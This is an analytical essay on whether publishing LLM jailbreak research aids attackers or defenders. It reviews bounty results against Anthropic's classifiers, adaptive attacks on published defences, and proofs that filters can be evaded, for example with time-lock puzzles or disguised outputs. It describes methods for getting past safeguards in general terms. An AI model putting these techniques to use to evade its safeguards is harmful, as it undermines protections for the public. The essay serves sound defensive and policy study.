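If most attackers rely on simple tricks, the elaborate attacks that researchers publish might be the greater danger. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) argue something close to this in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. They collected 2.2 million chatbot conversations, some from public hacking events, and compared jailbreaks with ordinary conversations on a dozen measures of complexity, such as length, range of vocabulary and how much the text could be compressed.

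Jailbreaks were hardly more complex than anything else people typed. On a scale from 0 (neither group tends to score higher) to 1 (one group always does), the average difference was 0.016. Users' attempts didn't grow more complex over time, while the chatbots' answers became less toxic. Creo and colleagues infer that ordinary users' jailbreaks have reached a limit in complexity and that safeguards are catching up. If so, new and complex jailbreaks may come only from academic research, and publishing one could give attackers an advantage until defenders adapt.

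This inference depends heavily on what counts as a jailbreak. For most of the data, Creo and colleagues used software that scores text for toxicity, such as insults, threats and obscenity. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the chatbot's messages scored above 0.5, and as a failed one if only the user's did. By this rule, about 36,000 succeeded and 74,000 failed. But a story full of swearing can pass the threshold without helping anyone do harm, and a calm, accurate answer about making a weapon might score below it. The falling scores therefore show that chatbots became less offensive, but not that they gave less dangerous help.

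The rule may also leave out the attacks the argument is about. Many elaborate jailbreaks disguise the request, so the software may find nothing toxic in the user's message and count the conversation as normal. That would make jailbreaks look simpler than they are.

The evidence for the time trend is weaker than the size of the collection suggests, because it comes from only one of the six datasets. Most of the improvement is also a single drop in June 2023, which Creo and colleagues attribute to an update of the models behind ChatGPT. They didn't measure where users got their prompts, so we can't tell from their data whether someone pasted a prompt from a paper or made it up.

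Academics are not the only people who devise complex jailbreaks. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, many of them elaborate. Most came from bug bounty participants and expert red-teamers rather than academic papers. Hughes and colleagues also saw increasingly elaborate methods on crime forums in 2026, which doesn't fit the idea of a ceiling on complexity.

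Creo and colleagues are more convincing on the narrower point that a powerful research attack could do real damage if it spread. The strongest attack Zhu and colleagues tested was an automated one that other researchers had described in a paper earlier in 2026. Some forum members might be able to use it, even though few could have invented it.

Attackers might not need the researchers' code. If a paper describes its method in full, withholding the code may delay an attacker with agents like those of Fang and colleagues by less than an hour. However, only eight of the attacks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt had no official code, and withholding code still hinders people who can't set up such agents. To slow down capable attackers, researchers have to leave steps out of the paper itself, and then other researchers can't easily check the result.

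### How much ability survives a jailbreak

A jailbreak can make a model worse at its task, because the model has to deal with the disguise or role-play as well as the question. Earlier work called this loss the jailbreak tax. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic measured it on five Claude models with five multiple-choice tests, mostly in biology. The questions were a harmless stand-in for the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a patient attacker would.

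When jailbroken, Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its performance on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% with no limit on its thinking time. Even jailbroken, it outscored an unjailbroken Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests. Zhu and colleagues warn developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model much less capable. The finding is more believable because Anthropic would benefit if jailbreaks ruined its models' answers.

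The loss was larger on questions that took more reasoning. Across all models, it averaged 21.8% on the test that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that relied mainly on recall. In a preliminary trial, Opus 4.6 lost 40% under some of the jailbreaks when it carried out a longer task as an agent. An attacker may therefore lose very little when seeking a fact but a good deal more on a long project. There were only five tests, so other differences between them could partly explain the pattern.

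A good classifier would also block most of these jailbreaks in practice. Zhu and colleagues tested them against Anthropic's current safety classifier with 25 harmful biology requests, and most almost never got through. Some complicated ones got through more than half the time but reduced the model's ability by about a third. Only the automated attack from the research literature combined a high success rate with a small loss of ability on every protected model, getting past the classifier at least 92% of the time and reducing ability by less than 5%.

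### What the unlocked model adds

Even a jailbreak that costs the model nothing may add little, because uplift depends on what the attacker could have used instead. Let *C* be the model's full ability, *t* the share that the jailbreak takes away, and *A* the ability of the best tool the attacker already has. The gain is then

*C* × (1 − *t*) − *A*.

Suppose, with invented scores, that a leading model scores 90 on some dangerous task and a free open-weight model scores 70. A jailbreak that lowers the leading model's score by 33.1% brings it down to about 60, so the attacker would do better with the free model. With a 7.7% reduction, the leading model still scores about 83, which is 13 points better than the free one. If next year's free model scores 85, that gain disappears, although the attacker is more dangerous than before. The most important public jailbreaks may then be those for the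 open-weight model.

In Anthropic's tests, the Fable 5 jailbreak gave a gain close to zero. The company's threat report defines uplift more broadly, as how much faster, wider and deeper an attacker could go with AI than without it. By that measure the gains were large, and some criminals went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. But an attacker who couldn't use Claude would often have used another model, so the comparison overstates how much attackers gained by getting past Claude's safeguards.

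*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that knowledge has rarely been the only obstacle to attacks with weapons of mass destruction. A group also needs materials and organisation, and must be willing to risk losing the support of the people it lives among. Some former Boko Haram members told Juelich they were open to using mass-casualty weapons, but the group has so far used AI for conventional ones. A jailbreak doesn't provide materials, though a jailbroken model might help a group plan and organise.

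Hacking has fewer obstacles of this kind. In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Anthropic says campaigns like this would previously have needed a team. The activist ran it for a month on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic credits this access, not a jailbreak, with removing the barrier to entry.

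## Do defenders learn from published attacks?

On the evidence so far, most attackers gain fairly little from published jailbreaks, so publication could be worthwhile even if it taught defenders only a modest amount. It might show them that a defence they trusted doesn't work, give them material for testing and training their safeguards, or reveal a weakness that leads them to build a new kind of safeguard. But a developer can get much of this by paying people to attack its models and keeping the results private, so the benefit of publication is limited to what defenders couldn't have learned that way.

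### Defences that failed once attackers adapted

Researchers who publish a defence usually report that it works. Other researchers have been checking these reports for about a decade, at first in image recognition. Defences there were meant to stop adversarial examples, which are pictures altered very slightly so that an AI system mislabels them. Typically, a team would propose a defence, test it with existing attacks and find it strong. Someone else would then break it with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that particular defence.

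This criticism led more designers of new defences to test them against adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that hardly any did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020.

Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past every one with existing tools, although almost all had passed their designers' own adaptive tests. Most of the thirteen added no protection. Some designers had combined their defence with training on adversarial examples, and many of these combinations were weaker than the training alone.

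Schneier's remark that anyone can design a cipher they can't break themselves seems to apply here too. But Tramèr and colleagues also suspected that earlier attack papers were partly to blame, because they showed only the final attack and not how its inventors had found it. So they wrote up each case starting from their first reading of the defence's paper, including their initial guesses about where the defence might be weak. They contacted the designers before publishing. One team didn't reply, and all the others agreed that the attacks worked.

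When researchers turned to language models, many went back to testing defences with old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) consider this testing worse than that of image defences ten years earlier. They attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Against two of the defences, a benchmark's ready-made attacks had success rates as low as 1%, but over 95% of adaptive attacks succeeded. Adaptive attacks succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to stop jailbreaks, and 71% of the time against a detector called PIGuard.

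Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants. Against some of the defences, an automated search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, while the human attackers together succeeded in all of them.

These results show that the near-zero rates in the original papers were very poor evidence of how a defence would hold up against someone trying to break it. They don't measure how easily a stranger could break a commercial chatbot. Only two of the twelve defences were mainly designed to stop jailbreaks. The rest protect against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads for its user, such as a web page. In the tests of detectors, the attackers could also see the detector's confidence score, which a company can hide.

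One of the twelve, MELON, partly relies on secrecy. It runs the model a second time with a hidden prompt and compares the two runs. Attackers who knew nothing about the defence succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for those who knew the paper and the code. Secrecy helped, as Kerckhoffs's critics would expect, but the defence was weak even with its secret intact.

Several of the people who did this work are at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which could have kept the results private. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could misuse their methods, but write that "not publishing these results would be more dangerous", because people would keep deploying defences that only looked strong. This is a good argument when the defence is public. Anyone can adopt a defence from a paper, and nobody tracks who has, so a private warning to its inventors would miss most of the people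 who need it.

### Old jailbreaks as tests and training data

Developers use published jailbreaks to test their models. OpenAI has used StrongReject, an academic benchmark of jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested Anthropic's safety classifiers with jailbreaks from the research literature, new ones from Anthropic's own red-teaming, and automatic changes to the text such as translation. Public tests are most useful to small developers, who can run them without hiring a red team.

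The scores are easy to misread, though. Nasr and colleagues list xAI and Meta's Llama team among those who reuse fixed sets of known attacks. In their experience, the defences that do best on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

Recent models resist the old attacks much better. The security firm 0DIN counted 130 working jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5, where the June shutdown cut testing short. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried automated attacks with 7,826 harmful requests and found that fixed ways of disguising a request had almost stopped working. Most of the successes came from attacks that kept adjusting to the model's replies. This is what one would expect if developers had learned to block the published tricks but couldn't yet stop attacks that adapt.

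Defenders may have improved without learning from published attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques. For GPT-5.6, it credits its own automated red-teaming with better coverage of universal jailbreaks. A company has some reason to credit its own work, but a developer that can generate thousands of attacks clearly depends less on other people's.

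Developers can also train defences on published jailbreaks, with conflicting results. Nasr and colleagues tested defences trained or tuned on earlier attacks, and adaptive attacks beat nearly all of them nearly every time. In image recognition, training on attacks helped much only when the developer generated new ones against the model at every step.

Sharma and colleagues had more success. To train their classifiers, they started with a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, had a language model write examples of both, and then rewrote the examples in many ways, including in the style of known jailbreaks. They also gave a model descriptions of known techniques and had it invent new attacks. To test whether the classifiers generalized, they held back 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from those rewrites. With the classifiers, the model refused over 95% of these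 attempts, compared with 14% without them.

So a classifier can learn from known attacks to recognise some unfamiliar ones. But the held-back attempts were also a fixed set. Some targeted classifiers in general, but no one revised them after they failed, as an attacker would.

It's hard to say how much the published jailbreaks contributed. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifiers generally improved as the examples were rewritten in more ways, but the rewriting mixed jailbreak styles with translation and paraphrase. One way to find out would be to train the same classifier without any technique from the research literature and measure how much worse it gets. Only a developer could easily run this experiment, and none seems to have published one.

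The model that invented new attacks worked from descriptions of techniques. If a description is enough, researchers can publish the general idea of a jailbreak, withhold the prompts, and still give developers most of what they need for training. But a description may also be enough for an attacker with a good AI agent, as Fang and colleagues showed.

### How Anthropic's classifiers changed

Anthropic has published more than other developers about how attacks changed one of its safeguards. In its first version of Constitutional Classifiers, one classifier checked the user's request, and a second checked the model's answer as the model wrote it and could stop the response midway.

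Anthropic first tested a prototype privately. It invited 405 people through the bug bounty company HackerOne and asked them for a jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, and Anthropic paid out $95,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype was far too strict for real use because it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

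The best-known published jailbreaks were not among the most successful attacks. Participants tried them, including versions of DAN, but did better by rewording the questions until they were nearly harmless, or by getting answers so long that the grading system gave them credit. By then, Anthropic seems to have solved the problem of published universal jailbreaks.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a second test to the public, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent a total of about 3,700 hours on it. The system held for the first five days. In the last two days, four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and they shared $55,000. In Anthropic's automated tests, 4.4% of jailbreak attempts had succeeded against an updated version of the system, probably close to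 the one in the public test.

The two tests differed in ways that make it hard to conclude that the public found what a private group had missed. The system in the public challenge was probably much less strict than the prototype. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer counted, which no real attacker would know. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have updated them.

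The challenge was public, but Anthropic withheld the jailbreaks and described the winning strategies only in a few general phrases. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* says the discoveries gave Anthropic areas to re-examine. HackerOne hosted the bounty, so it could be expected to say this, but there is good evidence for the claim.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that in further testing, Anthropic found that attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material or have the model disguise its answer. Two of the winning strategies in the public challenge had also disguised the model's output. The old design was vulnerable because the classifier that checked the answer had no access to the request. Anthropic built a single classifier that reads both together, instead of training the old one on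 more disguises. Reading the answer with the request makes many disguises easier to spot.

This cost 50% more to run, so Anthropic added a cheap first check that passes only suspicious conversations to the expensive classifier. In the final version, from January 2026, the first check is a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity. According to Anthropic, this version adds about 1% to computing costs, compared with 23.7% for the original system. The new system refuses 0.05% of real traffic.

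The table gives the bounty results for each design. A high-risk flaw is a jailbreak that got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. A universal jailbreak had to do this for all eight.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks | Running cost (old design = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 |
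| One classifier for both | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 |
| The same, with a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 28 |
| January 2026 version, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |

Anthropic emphasises that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the last version in about 1,700 hours. Alone, this is weaker evidence than it sounds. At the old design's rate, testers would have found about one universal jailbreak on average in 198,000 attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, they would have found none about a third of the time.

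Taken together, the newer designs look better. They had eight high-risk flaws in nearly a million attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. Anthropic had also raised the top reward to $35,000 for the last two tests and given participants practice questions, which should have made flaws easier to find. It had replaced four of the eight questions too, which could have made them easier or harder to find.

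A bounty also attracts only some of the people who could break a system. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues say that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and a lot of effort. CNAS notes that researchers have published stronger attacks since January 2026.

The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed from the start that Anthropic had made a universal jailbreak the goal of its private bounty, since a jailbreak that works for only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. The newer paper partly addresses this by counting high-risk flaws. But an attacker who needs the answer to only one question can still succeed without being counted in the paper's table.

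### Who found the flaws?

The flaws that led to the redesign came mostly from testing whose details stayed private. Cunningham and colleagues thank the bounty participants, HackerOne, the British and American government testers and FAR.AI. They don't say that a published jailbreak prompted any of the changes.

Published jailbreaks also supplied styles for the training data. The probes come from years of academic work on reading a model's internal activity. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI had already described a two-stage system in 2025. Published work on defences may therefore have helped the new design more than published attacks did.

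Private testing also depends on public knowledge. Participants in Anthropic's first bounty included university researchers and experienced red-teamers, and many started from published techniques. If nobody had published jailbreaks since 2022, Anthropic would have had far fewer skilled people to invite, though no single paper accounts for much of that benefit.

Developers also learned from private testing once the results were published. They can now read that checking requests and answers separately leaves a gap, without paying for 695,000 attempts to find it. Anthropic withheld some details of the first system to protect it, but other developers could still use the general lesson. They might never have heard about the gap if the bounty results had stayed secret.

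### Are most jailbreak papers worth writing?

Javier Rando, a security researcher who now works at Anthropic, thinks defenders learn nothing from most new jailbreak papers. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), he says academics have turned jailbreaking into a contest for slightly higher success rates. The early papers were valuable because they showed that refusal training could fail and that software could find jailbreaks automatically. Many later ones only exploit a known weakness, such as models' susceptibility to role-play prompts, a little better. Rando points out that researchers still test defences with an early automated attack called GCG and mostly ignore later improvements on it.

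He compares this with research on buffer overflows. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes more data into a part of its memory than fits there, which can let an attacker take control of the program. In 1996, a famous article, "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit", explained how to exploit one. The work that mattered after that introduced either a new way of exploiting the flaw, such as reusing code the program had already loaded, or a new defence, such as making the layout of memory unpredictable. Security researchers didn't publish hundreds of papers that each showed another overflow. The 2025 paper *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* makes a similar complaint about defenders, arguing that they patch particular attacks and leave many similar ones open.

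The comparison accurately describes what happened, but the two problems differ. Engineers knew exactly what went wrong in a buffer overflow, so one clear explanation taught them most of what they needed. Nobody can explain jailbreaks that precisely. Defenders may need many examples because they lack a theory, but they can now produce those examples themselves. Anthropic's training method can turn one description of a role-play jailbreak into many variations, so the hundredth paper on role-play teaches the company very little.

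Rando's colleagues raised other objections, which he answers in the version on ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a machine-learning conference. One was that even minor papers bring people into the field and build up knowledge. Rando largely agrees but would rather those people worked on more promising problems.

The best objection is that models are getting harder to break. Rando accepts this, but he attributes most of the improvement to the many hidden components companies put around their models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Position* that developers may be getting better at stopping the average attack while barely improving against the worst one. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this is happening, because companies change their systems without announcing it, which prevents researchers from repeating each other's tests.

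Anthropic's classifiers are some evidence against this pessimism. The one high-risk flaw in the January 2026 version took 30 hours to find, while FAR.AI broke DeepSeek's new model in 15 minutes with a jailbreak from social media. Thirty hours of skilled work would deter most of the forum members whom Hughes and colleagues studied, but only until someone else does the work and publishes the result. Everyone can then use the worst attack, so the average attack no longer matters much.

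Rando would still publish an attack that breaks a defence people claim is robust, or one that reveals a new kind of weakness. The papers by Tramèr and Nasr and their colleagues clearly meet this standard, and defenders learned something from them that they probably wouldn't have learned from private testing. A company's bounty covers the company's own models. Few people will pay for attacks on a defence from someone else's paper, and its designers have proved poor judges of it.

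The public usually has less to learn from a jailbreak for one company's model. If the company reads the reports it receives, it will learn as much from a private report as from a paper. Its competitors may have the same weakness, but a general description would be enough for them to look for it. Both the company and its competitors learn almost nothing from another working prompt for a familiar trick. The case for publication is stronger when the company has told customers and governments that its safeguards are robust, because they rely on that claim and have no other way to find out that it's wrong.

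## Can a model's safeguards be proven secure, as a cipher's can?

Most published defences for AI models have failed once someone seriously tried to break them. Cryptography once had much the same problem. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, recall that designers used to argue informally that a cipher was secure, and people believed it until someone broke the cipher. Cryptographers then learned to prove properties of their designs. If AI developers could do the same, they would depend much less on published attacks to learn whether a safeguard works.

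### What a cryptographic proof contains

A security proof starts with a game that defines what counts as a break. For encryption, the attacker picks two messages of equal length, someone flips a coin to choose which one to encrypt, and the attacker has to identify it. Guessing is right half the time, so only success beyond 50% counts. The game also specifies what the attacker can see and how much computing they can do. The proof is usually a reduction, an argument that anyone who wins the game could solve a problem that experts believe is hard.

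One of the simplest reductions is for a stream cipher. A generator stretches a short secret key into a long string of bits that looks random. To encrypt a message, the sender flips each bit where the string has a 1. The assumption is that nobody can tell the generator's strings from truly random ones.

Suppose an attacker wins the game 60% of the time. A tester can then use this attacker to check whether a given string came from the generator. The tester picks one of the attacker's two messages by coin flip, encrypts it with the string, and has the attacker guess which message it was. If the string is truly random, the encrypted text is random too and contains no information about the message, so the attacker is right exactly 50% of the time. If the string came from the generator, the attacker is right 60% of the time. If the tester answers "generator" whenever the attacker is right, they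 will give that answer 10 percentage points more often for the generator's strings than for random ones, which contradicts the assumption. So if nobody can achieve a gap larger than some small number *ε*, nobody can win the game with probability above ½ + *ε*.

The conclusion depends on an assumption that nobody has proved. SIKE had a proof of this kind, but in 2022 two researchers broke the scheme by solving the problem that the proof assumed was hard. Cryptographers often use AES as the generator in a stream cipher, and the proof then shows that the encryption is secure if AES is. But there is no proof that breaking AES would require solving an older problem. Cryptographers trust it because people have attacked it publicly for more than 25 years without success.

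A proof also covers only the attacker it describes. The reduction above assumes that the sender uses each stretch of the string once. WEP, the old Wi-Fi encryption, had an imperfect generator, but it also reused stretches, which would have been a serious flaw even with a perfect one. Hall and colleagues see a benefit in stating such limits openly. Customers learn what a system doesn't protect against, and if an assumption fails, everyone knows which designs to abandon.

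### What is missing for a model

Villa and colleagues have written a similar game for AI. The attacker chooses the prompt, and perhaps some of the material the model reads, and wins if the answer is unacceptable. Models sometimes give unacceptable answers even when nobody is attacking them, so an attack is measured by how much it raises that rate. The game needs a rule for judging whether an answer is acceptable, given the prompt and its context. Villa and colleagues assume such a rule exists, though they accept that nobody can write one for a general-purpose system. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser described the same problem in aligning AI with human values, which she called "a moving target" in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025).

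Even an agreed rule would be unreliable when the same answer can serve attack or defence, as with the code repairs in the Fable 5 case. If an attacker and a defender send the same request in the same context and get the same answer, the rule has to treat them alike, so its result will be wrong for one of them. A developer can add the customer's identity to the context, as Anthropic in effect does by offering Mythos only to vetted organisations, but security then depends on the vetting.

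A proof by reduction also needs a hard problem, and nobody has found a well-studied mathematical problem that a person would have to solve to jailbreak a model. Villa and colleagues prove that if a model is secure in one respect and a filter is secure in another, the combination is secure in both, but this requires a secure filter to begin with.

Finally, the strength of a cipher and the strength of a safeguard are measured in different units. Cryptographers count computing steps, and each extra bit of key doubles the work of trying every key. AI developers count testers' hours, but the work done in an hour depends on the tester's skill and tools and on which attacks are already public.

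*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) describes part of the difficulty in logical terms. "No attack ever succeeds" is a claim about every possible input, so one successful attack refutes it, but no number of failed attacks can prove it. The same is true of AES, but AES hasn't changed since 2001 and everyone agrees on what would count as a break, so evidence of its security has accumulated over years of failed attacks. Developers replace their models every few months, and failed attacks on the old model are only weak evidence that the new one is secure.

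### Proofs that some safeguards must fail

Nobody has proved a chatbot's safeguards secure in general, but several groups have proved that certain kinds of safeguard can't be perfect.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Training leaves the bad part with a small weight *α*. A suitable prompt works as evidence that the text belongs to the bad part, and each sentence of it shifts the odds further in that direction. If a sentence adds at least *β* on average to the logarithm of the odds, then a prompt of

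(1/*β*) × (ln(1/*α*) + ln(1/*ε*) + ln 4)

sentences is enough to make the model behave almost as badly as its bad part, to within *ε* on a scale from −1 to +1.

The researchers estimated these quantities on Meta's Llama models. Nobody can extract the bad part of a real model, so they substituted a copy fine-tuned to behave badly. They got values of 18 to 30 for ln(1/*α*) and 5 to 20 for *β*. With *ε* at 0.1, the formula gives prompts of roughly one to seven sentences.

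With a cipher, a slightly longer key makes the attacker's job enormously harder. In this formula, by contrast, making the bad behaviour a million times rarer adds only about 14 to the sum in brackets, so at *β* = 5 the attacker needs fewer than three extra sentences.

The theorem applies to a model without a separate filter. It exempts any behaviour that training has removed completely, and a strict limit on prompt length could in principle prevent the rest. The experiments by Wolf and colleagues also tested attitudes, such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration. A model that can be prompted to express hostile attitudes may still be unable to give working instructions for making a nerve agent.

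Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider filters that judge text by its meaning. Their first argument uses Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it would do a particular kind of harm. A filter therefore can't identify all harmful programs without mistakes. They concede that the theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. The theorem also applies to virus scanners, which still catch many viruses.

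The second argument applies to answers of limited length. It assumes that a user can tell the model to disguise its answer by any reversible rule, and that the user may know how to reverse it. Any innocent-looking text could then be a harmful one in disguise, so a filter that sees only the answer has to allow everything or nothing. The strict result requires a model that follows such instructions perfectly, and it doesn't cover a filter that reads the request and the answer together, as Anthropic's newer classifiers do.

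Glukhov and colleagues also point out that someone can collect harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble them into something harmful. A filter that checks one answer at a time can't detect this. But the user must already know how the pieces fit together, which limits how much the model helps.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) assumes a model that can produce every finite text. A perfect filter, which blocks everything forbidden and allows everything permitted, then exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. Otherwise every filter is wrong about infinitely many texts. The result is less serious than it sounds, because the theorem does not account for how often those texts come up. The paper also shows that, for any fixed pattern of use, some filter blocks everything forbidden and almost nothing permitted,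 though no general method will find it. Real models also have a maximum output length, so they have finitely many possible answers and a perfect filter exists in principle.

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) proves that no single set of parameters can exactly match both an ideal response to harmful requests and a different ideal response to harmless ones. The proof assumes that the model computes a very smooth kind of function, whose values in one small region determine its values everywhere else. The model might still come close to both ideals, and the proof doesn't establish how close.

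### Filters weaker than the model they guard

A filter has to check every request, so developers usually make it much smaller and faster than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference in computing power can make the filter fail. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve, however many computers work on it.

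In the standard puzzle, the solver starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, the product of two primes. With the toy values *r* = 2, *n* = 7 × 11 = 77 and *t* = 10, the solver needs ten squarings to get the answer, 16. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024, and someone who knows the primes can replace that exponent with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The remainder is 4, and 2<sup>4</sup> is 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and a very large *t*, the solver may need hours to find the answer, while the setter, who chose the primes, can find it almost instantly.

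In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request in such a puzzle and hides it in an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't. The argument is a reduction, like the one for the stream cipher, except that it protects the attacker. A fast filter that could tell these prompts from innocent ones could also break the puzzle, which cryptographers believe is impossible.

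Ball and colleagues prove that some models exist for which every fast filter fails, but they don't prove this for all models. They concede that the model they construct, which looks for puzzles in its prompts and follows the instructions it finds in them, may seem contrived. The headline in Quanta Magazine therefore overstates the theorem. But the same article reports that the weakness has also been exploited in practice, by a team led by Jaiden Fairoze of Berkeley that used the gap between filter and model to get forbidden answers from several commercial models.

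The revised paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), concludes that a filter needs about as much computing power as the model and access to the model's internals. Anthropic's newest classifier uses the model's internals, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, but that doesn't prove the classifier works.

A companion theorem covers filters on the model's answers, even filters with more computing power than the model. Its proof constructs the measure of harm as well as the model, and the measure counts an answer as harmful if it contains a locked message. Villa and colleagues object that the model and the measure in effect share a hidden channel, and that such a model would fail their requirement to behave properly when nobody is attacking. Ball and colleagues accept that a filter on answers is easy to build wherever harm is easy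 to recognise. Their theorem is therefore more worrying for harm that is hard to recognise, such as a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers, than for obvious harm, such as a recipe for nerve gas.

### An attack can exist and still cost too much

Even AES can always be broken by trying every key. With 128-bit keys, a machine testing a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. Cryptographers accept this because they care about how much time and computing power an attack takes.

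The theorems about AI models mostly show that an attack exists. Wolf and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how long the attacker's prompt has to be. A security proof would need a lower limit on the effort a successful attack takes, and nobody has one for a real chatbot. The theorems also don't explain why FAR.AI could break some leading models easily and others not at all, since they give no reason to think that some models are harder to break than others.

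### Guarantees that cover part of the problem

Some researchers have proved more modest guarantees. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, offer one for small changes to a prompt. Their system makes many copies of the request, deletes random parts of each, runs the model on what remains and combines the results. An attacker who has changed only a few words can't have affected most of the shortened copies, because most don't contain those words.

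Suppose, as a simplified example, that a request has 100 words, each fragment keeps 20 of them at random, and the model refuses every fragment of the original request. If an attacker replaces *k* words, the share of fragments containing none of the new words is

C(100 − *k*, 20) / C(100, 20),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. While this share is above half, a majority of fragments is certain to get a refusal.

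| Words replaced | Fragments with none of them | Refusal guaranteed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | yes |
| 2 | 64% | yes |
| 3 | 51% | yes |
| 4 | 40% | no |

A jailbreak that rewrites the whole request is far outside such a guarantee. Cheng and colleagues also report that their method cut the success rate of one family of automated attacks on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2% while keeping 94.1% of the model's usefulness. These figures are test results rather than proofs, and defenses with good test results have often failed when attackers adapted. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents a related method that also works on closed models, and reports that it remained effective against adaptive attacks.

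Amer and colleagues describe a stronger guarantee for AI agents. A monitor that checks every action before it happens can stop exactly the forbidden ones, provided someone has listed them. No filter can always determine from a program's text whether the program will ever do something forbidden. A company could use such a monitor to ensure that an agent never transfers money without approval. Dangerous advice is harder to control, because the only action the monitor can check is the delivery of a text, and the harm comes later, when somebody acts on it.

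### How anonymous data got a proof

Hall and colleagues use data anonymisation as an example of published attacks changing a whole field. Organisations used to consider people anonymous once their names were removed from the records. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that date of birth, sex and postcode were enough to single out 87% of Americans. In 2006 AOL released the searches of about 650,000 users with numbers in place of names, and reporters from *The New York Times* soon tracked down user 4417749, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. Two years later Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov identified Netflix customers by comparing their supposedly anonymous film ratings with public ones.

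Researchers tried to patch the old approach with rules such as *k*-anonymity, which required every record to look the same as at least *k* − 1 others. Critics then pointed out that if all *k* people have the same disease, the data still reveal it. Anonymisation was being repeatedly patched and attacked, as jailbreak defences are now.

In 2006 Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues got out of this cycle by changing the goal. Their definition, differential privacy, doesn't promise that nobody will ever learn anything about you. It promises that whatever someone publishes from the data would have been almost as likely without your record. For any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's record, and any set *S* of possible results, a procedure *M* has to satisfy

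Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e<sup>*ε*</sup> × Pr[*M*(*D*′) is in *S*].

At *ε* = 0.1, one person's record can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely. Adding random noise with an average size of about 10 to a count is enough to publish it with this guarantee. The proof holds whatever else the attacker knows, whereas attackers had used outside knowledge to defeat the older methods. Privacy losses from several releases also add up predictably, so the total for ten releases at *ε* = 0.1 is at most 1.

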